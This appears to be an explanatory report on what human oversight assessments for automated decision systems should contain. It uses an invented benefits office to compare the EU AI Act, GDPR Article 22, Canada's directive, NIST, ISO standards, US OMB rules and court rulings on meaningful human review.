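# Human oversight assessments in AI risk frameworks: what they should require and where they fall short

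## What is a human oversight assessment?

A human oversight assessment is the part of a risk or impact assessment that records who oversees an automated system, what powers and resources they have, and what evidence the organisation has that the oversight will work. Organisations write one because many laws and risk frameworks require them to show that people stay involved when software makes or recommends decisions. Human review of the output is the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes work, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an analysis that draws on policing. But "human review" covers very different arrangements, so the assessment has to establish which one the organisation has.

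An invented benefits office can serve as an example. People apply for an income-tested payment, and software compares what they declare with tax and payroll records. When a claim looks doubtful, the software recommends refusal, and a caseworker must approve each refusal before the letter goes out. The office bought the software from a company. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, that company is the provider because it develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The office is the deployer because it uses the system.

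The office might describe its safeguard in one line: a human approves every refusal. An assessor would want to know a good deal more.

- Who are the reviewers, and do they know both the benefit rules and the software's known failures?
- Do they look at a claim before the refusal takes effect, or after the money has stopped?
- Do they see the claimant's documents, or only the recommendation and a score?
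- How many files must each of them clear in a shift?
- Can they reject a recommendation on their own authority, and can they halt the software if they notice a run of similar mistakes?
- Whom can a refused claimant reach, and can that person change the outcome?

Real checklists contain similar items. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes items on a maximum workload per shift, authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal, and appeal routes that affected people can easily use. It also includes performance measures, such as how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system. The EDPS offers the checklist as an aid to self-assessment and warns against using it as a formal test of compliance.

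The item about what reviewers see becomes harder to satisfy as software takes over more of their work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that people can oversee a narrow tool because it produces a score or category with known accuracy on a defined task, and the reviewer only has to judge whether that output makes sense in context. A general-purpose system that reads the file and writes the analysis automates the reviewer's own reasoning. A caseworker would have to redo much of that analysis to check it properly, and the office would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

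### Forms of oversight

People use the term "human in the loop" loosely, partly because it comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where an operator must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. Someone who labels training data is "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense but may never see a decision about a claimant.

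A narrower meaning is more useful for an assessment. A human is in the loop when no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, as with the caseworkers' approvals. A human is on the loop when the system acts by default and a person watches and can step in. The benefits office would have a human on the loop if refusals went out automatically every evening unless a supervisor held one back.

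A person may also review a decision only after it has been made, and only if somebody asks. Under EU rules on online platforms, for example, software may make the initial decision to remove a post, and qualified staff get involved only afterwards, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2025). In the benefits office, this would mean that nobody looks at a refusal until the claimant objects. Claimants who don't understand the letter, or who give up, would get no human review.

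Offices can mix these forms and vary their coverage. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that monitoring may cover every output or only samples. An office that says "We monitor the system" could therefore have a supervisor who reads every refusal or only one in fifty.

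### Necessary links and correctors

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that describing a person as "in" or "on" the loop obscures the difference that matters. They propose a causal test instead, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made, the person is a necessary link in the process, a role they compare to a gate. If a decision is made anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, even if it has become routine, while a short window for vetoing an automatic decision is a switch. A widely used scale of automation levels puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if they differed only in degree.

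Correction can also happen at different times. A supervisor may hold back a refusal before it takes effect, or read the month's logs and adjust the software for future cases. Managers may set limits in advance, for instance by barring the software from recommending refusal when a claimant's income records conflict. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives nearly the same example, in which a welfare system that finds conflicting income records should alert a person and, where necessary, hand the case over. Review on request is harder to fit into the scheme because it reverses an individual decision that has already taken effect.

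Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for somebody who is systematically prepared to monitor the system, and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They tie the term to the corrective role. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every file is necessary to the process but does not oversee it. They conclude that a well-implemented switch may protect people better than the gate that some legal wording seems to demand, because a person whose action keeps the process running becomes part of it. That person gains familiarity with the system but may lose critical distance from it, and becomes exposed to automation bias.

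Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output, including its omissions, without enough independent checking. For example, a caseworker might approve a refusal because the software recommended it, or overlook a payslip because the software didn't flag it. The EDPS reports this tendency even among veteran radiologists, so experience does not seem to remove it.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) ranks the two roles differently, assigning in-the-loop review to medium and high risks and on-the-loop supervision to low ones. Its scheme would keep the caseworkers' approvals, since a wrong refusal can leave someone without income.

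The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Baum and Laux offer a conceptual argument, without measurements, and they compare a well-prepared corrector with a careless approver. Preparation, time and authority appear to explain most of the difference, and an office could give all three to its approvers. The two roles also fail differently, since refusals wait if the caseworkers are away but go out if a supervisor on the loop is away. Baum and Laux also note that a corrector must stay vigilant despite having little to do most of the time. For decisions that take money from people, it seems sensible to keep the approval step and add a corrector outside it.

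Small offices may have nobody to spare for monitoring the software, so the caseworker who approves refusals is also expected to notice when it goes wrong. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles but treat it as a design problem. They suggest having somebody independent look for patterns across many decisions, or designing the interface to show where the caseworker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

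### What oversight is for

An assessor needs to know what the person is supposed to achieve, as well as where the person stands. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers rarely specify this, and they identify nine possible roles, including slowing a system down and protecting somebody's job. For decisions about individuals, the three most important purposes are catching errors, keeping discretion and dignity in the decision, and establishing who is responsible for it. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites Eggert's similar division of "meaningful human control" into problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility.

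Software can get facts wrong or reproduce a bias in its data. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, and when no reply came, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what reviewers added. But the 44% error rate suggests that having a person review accusations is not enough to make them reliable.

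Discretion concerns cases where a generally sound rule does not fit the individual. A medical risk calculator may reasonably assume that a blood transfusion is available, but a doctor who knows that the patient refuses transfusions on religious grounds should adjust the result. Dignity is harder to define. On a strong view, a decision is more humane simply because a person made it, which gives an assessor nothing to check. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker view more palatable, on which the person has to do something for the claimant, such as hearing the circumstances, giving reasons or making it possible to contest the outcome. An assessor can check whether the person does these things.

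Responsibility requires someone who can fairly answer for the outcome, such as a physician with the information, time and authority to reject a software recommendation. Organisations can also blame someone who had no real influence. Elish and Hwang, whose work Crootof and colleagues discuss, call such a person a "liability sponge". After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, although a confusing navigation system had contributed to the crash. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system across its destroyers.

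One arrangement can therefore serve one purpose and fail another. If the caseworkers sign every refusal but have only two minutes for each file, the office can always identify who was responsible, but wrong refusals will still go out. If an audit team rereads a tenth of all refusals every month and corrects the software's settings, future errors should fall, but most refused claimants will still have nobody who listens to them. Patient telephone staff who cannot reopen cases may treat claimants with respect but correct no errors. An assessment needs to state which purpose each person serves because each purpose requires different evidence. Error counts help in evaluating the audit team, for example, but are little help in judging whether claimants can get a hearing.

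### How oversight enters the risk score

A human oversight assessment is usually one part of a larger document in which the organisation estimates how much harm a system could do, lists its safeguards, and records the risk that remains. Human oversight is one of those safeguards, often listed near the end. The AI Act, as reproduced in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after other measures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats it as one layer of a wider structure, because oversight cannot address every risk.

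The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments, with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A project that scores 90 for risk, or 53% of the maximum, is in Level III, "high impact". The deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, "moderate impact". The government's rules require more human involvement at higher levels, so a department that reports good safeguards, including human override, may be required to involve humans less.

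A completed form shows how little a department may have to establish to earn those points. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts old unemployment insurance claims by whether a recalculation would change the benefit. In that version of the questionnaire, the department earned two points for answering "yes" to whether the system enables human override, and one more for logging the overrides. No question covered how often officers catch a wrong classification. Three points rarely determine a score, and this project received no deduction, but the department earned the points for having an override, regardless of its effect.

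The benefits office can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose its software wrongly recommends refusal 100 times a year. If caseworkers correct a share *c* of those recommendations (their catch rate), 100 × (1 − *c*) wrong refusals remain. If the office assumes a catch rate of 90% in its assessment, it will report ten wrong refusals a year, even if the true rate is 30% and there are seventy. The office can make this error in good faith by counting the approval step as a working safeguard without testing it. Langer and colleagues see this danger in checklists generally, because an auditor can confirm that staff received training and that a stop button exists without learning whether anyone detects a bad output.

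Because of the understated figure, managers who would have sent the software back to the provider over seventy wrong refusals may accept it when only ten are reported, and they have less reason to look for a fault in the software. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design problem, and an organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risk.

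## What do laws and risk frameworks ask the assessment to contain?

Most rules on human oversight require somebody to be involved and leave the details to the organisation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about risk-scoring tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green looked for the central principle in each document and found three approaches.

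| Approach | Documents | Laws or bills | Guidance | US risk-scoring tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Call for "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The best-known limit on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which many other countries have copied. Twelve of the policies in this group explicitly let people ask for a human to reconsider a machine's decision.

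Some documents stress that officials remain free to disagree with the software. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS tool for predicting rearrest, wrote that staff should use their professional judgment and override the score where appropriate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing on the understanding that they would exercise discretion over each defendant's score.

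Some policies call for "meaningful" human input out of concern that a person's presence can be a token gesture. A Washington State law, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green draws three components from them. Reviewers need to have the competence and authority to override the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the software's recommendation.

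These approaches would lead to very different assessments. The benefits office can show that a decision is not solely automated, at least on the letter of many of these laws, just by pointing to the caseworker who clicks "approve". To show discretion, it must add that caseworkers may refuse approval. To show meaningful input, it would need evidence about their knowledge, their authority and how they actually read a file. Green did not draw a random sample, so the counts apply only to this collection of laws and guidance. In this collection, the most demanding wording appears mostly in guidance, which organisations can usually ignore without breaking a law.

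### What the AI Act requires providers to build in

Green counted the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act among the seven documents that call for meaningful input. The final Act is much more detailed and divides the work between the provider and the deployer.

The EU AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, the administration of justice and eligibility for public benefits. The benefits office's software would fall under the last of these, even with the caseworkers' approvals. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. The restriction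 in GDPR Article 22, by contrast, does not apply to decisions with real human involvement.

Article 14 concerns design. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
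- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

This list overlaps with the components Green found but is weaker on one. The guidance Green collected says reviewers should consider all the relevant information, while Article 14 only requires that they can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. A provider could arguably meet that requirement with an on-screen warning.

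The overseer must be *able* to do everything on the list, "as appropriate and proportionate". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal analysis of liability for AI oversight, interprets the article as requiring that a human can override the system, not that a human is present. On that reading, the benefits software needs an override function, but the Act does not require the office to have a caseworker approve every refusal, and a supervisor on the loop might be enough.

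The one exception covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this requirement is a gate, while the general abilities to override and stop a system are switches. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work where the rule is judged disproportionate.

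The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. It must also record its reasoning. Annex IV of the Act requires the system's technical documentation to include an assessment of the human oversight measures needed under Article 14. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a human oversight assessment from providers, but outsiders will rarely examine it before the system goes on sale. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones currently involve notified bodies, the independent organisations that check conformity with the Act, so the company that sells software to the benefits office would assess its own compliance.

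*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a list of questions for organisations that use language models in hiring. The questions include who is responsible for oversight (the developer, the recruiter or somebody else), whether the measures left to the deployer are feasible, and whether the provider and deployer keep exchanging feedback as new risks emerge. A provider could comply with the wording of Article 14 without saying who is responsible, because the article covers what "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" can do and leaves the deployer to assign them.

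### What deployers must arrange

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

The word "support" matters most for workload. An assessor could reasonably argue that an office does not support caseworkers if it gives them two minutes for a forty-page file. But the Act sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the duty narrowly, as requiring only that deployers assign the task to competent personnel.

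Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers for mitigating automation bias as asymmetric. Article 14 names the bias and places the detailed duty on the provider, who can change the interface and write a warning. The provider cannot change how many files a caseworker receives, whether managers count overrides against staff, or whether anybody has time to phone a claimant. The deployer decides these things, but Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias.

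In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened the general duty in Article 4 to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now "take measures to support" staff in developing that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still separately requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training. An office that relies on a general AI course for all its employees may therefore satisfy Article 4 without satisfying Article 26.

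The regulation also added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. The Commission could use the guidelines to specify how much time counts as support, but the regulation does not require this.

### What some deployers must write down

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the part of the Act that most resembles the document the benefits office has to write. It applies to fewer organisations than Article 26. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry out the assessment before they first use a stand-alone high-risk system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. Other private companies must do so only if they use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that uses software to reject job applicants must assign a competent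 overseer under Article 26 but does not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain. The deployer describes:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how it will implement human oversight measures, "according to the instructions for use";
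- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

The benefits office could answer the oversight item in a short paragraph saying that trained caseworkers review every recommended refusal, can see the factors behind it, and can reject it in line with the provider's manual. That would describe how the office implements oversight, but it would leave out the number of files per shift and how many wrong recommendations the caseworkers catch. The item does not clearly require either figure. The item on frequency covers how often the office uses the system, so the office could state that the software runs every night on all new claims without mentioning how long a caseworker has for each one.

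A deployer may also rely on earlier assessments of similar cases, including the provider's. This saves work where the risks are alike, but it is doubtful for oversight because the provider probably wrote its assessment without knowing the deployer's staffing. The Digital Omnibus also allows the deployer to copy or cross-refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, the privacy assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. An assessor may therefore have to read two documents to find out who the reviewers are.

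After finishing the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) of the results and submits a completed template. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval. The consequences of skipping the assessment are less certain than for other breaches, because the Act's main list of infringements that carry fines includes the deployer's duties under Article 26 but omits Article 27. Much will depend on the penalties that member states set in national law.

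The template could still make the written assessment more demanding. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traced the roots of the duty and set out elements for a model template more than two years before an official draft appeared. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced that draft on 16 November 2026. The draft follows the structure of Article 27, comes with an explanatory notice, and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version. Thousands of offices may have to work out their reviewers' caseloads if it includes a question about them, but they can keep describing their override button instead if it only repeats the wording of the article.

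Organisations that look for help online may not learn about the duty. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined twelve tools that help organisations find out which parts of the Act apply to them. Five covered the deployer duties in Article 26, and only three covered Article 27.

### When the EU duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. Some guidance has appeared in the meantime, including a guide of more than thirty pages on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

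Secondary sources disagree about whether Article 27's start date was postponed with the rest. Compliance Kit's *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, a practitioners' guide, wrongly gives the date as 2 August 2026 and describes the article as unaffected by the Omnibus. Article 1(40) of the amending regulation resets the start date for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, except Article 6(5), and Article 27 is in Section 3. Because Article 27 covers only stand-alone systems, its new date is 2 December 2027, not the 2028 date for products. The European Commission gives the same date in its notice about the template. The confusion may arise because the Omnibus also edits Article 27 directly, but those edits concern only the data protection cross-references and the template.

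If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the relevant start date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The law firm Cooley lists 2030 as the new deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but the regulation places the date in a paragraph about systems that predate the rules, so it seems to apply only to those systems. On that reading, a benefits office that installs a newly released system in January 2028 must assess it before first use. If the office installed the same software in 2026 and its design stays the same, it has until August 2030.

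### Canada's directive and its scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already applies to federal departments, whose duties depend on the impact level produced by a scored questionnaire. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions with "high" or "very high" impact need specific points of human intervention, and "the final decision must be made by a human". The government has since revised the directive.

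Under that wording, when a 15% deduction moves a department's project from Level III to Level II, a human no longer has to make the final decision, even if points for human override helped earn the deduction. This makes some sense if the other safeguards are strong.

The Canadian system requires more outside scrutiny. Departments must publish the results of the questionnaire, and an expert must review any system at Level II or above before it is used. The reviewer can come from, for example, a university, another government body or a contractor. The reviewer might ask how the caseworkers perform, but the questionnaire does not require the department to have those figures ready.

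### The voluntary frameworks: NIST and ISO

The most widely cited framework in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. Organisations adopt it voluntarily. It divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and lists outcomes for each. Under one outcome, MAP 3.5, an organisation should have processes for human oversight that are "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with its own policies. Another, MAP 3.4, covers the proficiency of the people who operate the system.

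The word "assessed" could cover anything from holding a meeting about the oversight process to planting known errors in caseworkers' files and counting how many they find. NIST's companion Playbook leans towards the more demanding meaning. It suggests evaluating oversight practices for validity and reliability, and testing them again after major changes. These are only suggestions within a voluntary framework, but they come closer than anything in the AI Act's oversight articles to testing whether reviewers catch mistakes. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise the framework, but the changes it specified concerned references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not human oversight.

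ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The standard calls for AI impact assessments as part of that management system, according to an assessment template from Aona, which sells AI risk software. Its guidance includes human oversight capabilities, processes and tools among the things an organisation can document in such an assessment. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, followed in 2025 with more detailed advice on conducting and recording impact assessments.

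An accredited auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, an outside check that NIST's framework lacks. But the auditor examines the management system. If the benefits office has a procedure for assigning reviewers, follows it and keeps records, it may well pass even if the reviewers miss most wrong refusals, unless it has set itself a target for catching them. ISO/IEC 42005 offers only guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

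### US federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, sets binding rules for their use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, replaced a memo from the previous administration. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these systems, and had to stop using any system that didn't comply unless they obtained a waiver.

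Those practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, and a way for people to appeal. The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must also review it independently. Human oversight is a separate practice and is not among the assessment's required contents. An agency must provide suitable oversight, but it could complete the impact assessment without describing the people who oversee the system.

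The memo does not govern private companies or state agencies, and state law may not require assessments from them either. Aona reports that Colorado's SB 189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the state's earlier mandates for impact assessments with transparency duties.

### How the requirements compare

The table compares the documents on the points an assessor would need to settle for the benefits office. "Identified" means the organisation must at least specify which people or roles will do the reviewing.

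| | Who must assess? | Must a reviewer be identified? | Must time and workload be stated? | Is evidence of effectiveness required? | Does anyone outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers, in their technical documentation; deployers have duties but no general written assessment | Partly: deployers must assign competent people, but need not name them in a document | No | No set measure of reviewers' performance | Notified bodies for biometric systems and some products; otherwise authorities, mainly after launch |
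| **AI Act, Article 27** (from December 2027) | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some users of AI in credit and insurance | Not expressly: describe how oversight is implemented | No | No | Authority receives the results; no approval needed |
| **Canada's directive and questionnaire** | Federal departments | Partly: a human makes the final decision at the two highest levels (2021 wording) | No | No: points for having and logging an override | Expert review from Level II; published results |
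| **NIST framework** (2023) | Nobody; voluntary | Partly: define oversight roles | No | Suggested in the Playbook | No |
| **ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005** (2023, 2025) | Organisations that adopt them | Partly: assign roles and responsibilities | No | No set measure | Auditor, if the organisation seeks certification to 42001 |
| **US memo M-25-21** (2025) | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | No: operators need training, but the assessment need not identify them | No | Tests of the system, with no set measure of reviewers | Independent reviewer inside the agency |

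The column on time and workload is empty. The closest any of these documents comes is Article 26, which mentions "support" but gives no figure. The column on effectiveness is nearly empty, with NIST's suggestion as the main exception. Green argued in 2022 that agencies should have to produce empirical evidence for their oversight before adopting an algorithm, but none of these documents requires this. Both subjects can be put in writing, since the EDPS's voluntary checklist covers them.

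Under every scheme in the table, the benefits office could submit its paperwork without stating how much time caseworkers have for each file. Suppose each caseworker clears 200 files in a seven-hour shift. With no breaks, that leaves about two minutes per file to open the claimant's documents, compare them with the tax records and decide whether the software is right. Anyone who saw that figure in an assessment would question whether the caseworkers could do more than read the recommendation.

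## When does human review count as real in law?

The two minutes caseworkers spend on each file also affect which rules apply to the benefits office. If Article 22 of the GDPR stopped applying whenever a person was involved in a decision, the office could avoid its restrictions by paying someone to click "approve".

According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), Article 22 applies only when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has a legal effect or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so the only open question for the benefits office is whether the refusal rests solely on automated processing.

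If the office's refusals are solely automated, they need a legal basis that most human decisions don't. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only where they are necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises them, or where the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office would normally need an authorising law with suitable safeguards, since it has no contract with its claimants and people who need the money are hardly free to refuse consent. Where the basis is contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

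People are also entitled to more information about a decision if it is solely automated. The GDPR gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo reports that a company that considers its method a trade secret must take that claim to an authority or a court rather than refuse to answer. An office that classes its refusals as human decisions may conclude that it doesn't owe claimants this explanation.

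In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer routinely approves the software's output without scrutiny. They said a real reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. They also interpreted the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if no affected person has objected.

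### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to data law. The package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the Commission's text would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The EU had not adopted the change by mid-November 2026. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported on 12 October that the data package had not yet reached negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned.

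The change to Article 22 may not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the change. But that draft dates from around March, seven months before the Council settled its position. Members of the Parliament have also tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, by the count of the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. For now the existing article applies. The dispute is mainly about when the law should permit solely automated decisions, so even if the Commission prevails, organisations will probably still have to work out whether their own decisions are solely automated.

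### What courts and regulators have decided

In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered the relationship between a score and the person who uses it. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down a loan applicant, who then asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

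The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the credit bureau's customer "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would fall into a gap, because the bank would owe them an explanation without understanding the score, and the credit bureau that understood it would owe them none.

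This weakens the defence that a human took the final step. If the benefits office's caseworkers approve nearly every recommended refusal, a claimant could argue that they draw strongly on the software and that the real decision came earlier. That argument goes beyond the ruling, which concerned a score that one company supplied to another, whereas the caseworkers work for the office that runs the software. The court also did not say how much reliance is "strong". A bank might follow the lowest scores almost automatically but treat middling ones as one factor among several, and it is unclear whether it would be drawing strongly on the score in both cases.

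In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human review within a single company, Uber. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that its software only raised the alert, and that specialist staff then investigated and decided. A district court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and had not spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as solely automated decisions.

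The Uber ruling is the most relevant to the benefits office, because Uber lost even though it had named a team of reviewers and described what they did. The office could probably describe its caseworkers just as well, but it would have more trouble showing what they know about the software's failures, or that anyone contacts claimants before refusing their claims.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty on Uber, €824,990,000, over related practices after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated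 decisions. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

Uber has appealed. It says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). The fine shows how expensive it can be to leave people out altogether, but it gives less guidance on how much a human reviewer must do, because the authority treated these deactivations as fully automated and did not have to decide whether weak human review was enough.

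### The UK's test

Under UK statute, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test is in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The change does not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The UK also relaxed its rules on decisions made by software alone. Organisations may now make significant decisions this way if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations, offer human intervention, and let them contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records,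 which many benefits offices hold.

In draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator explains what it expects of a reviewer. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
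- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank automatically decides whether to raise a customer's credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the decision. The ICO treats these decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement, even though a person is available to review them.

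People who work on the system before it decides a case do not count as reviewers either. Those who design or build the software act too early to influence a particular outcome, and someone who only enters the data leaves the decision to the software. The benefits office therefore can't rely on the experts who chose the software's settings, however careful they were.

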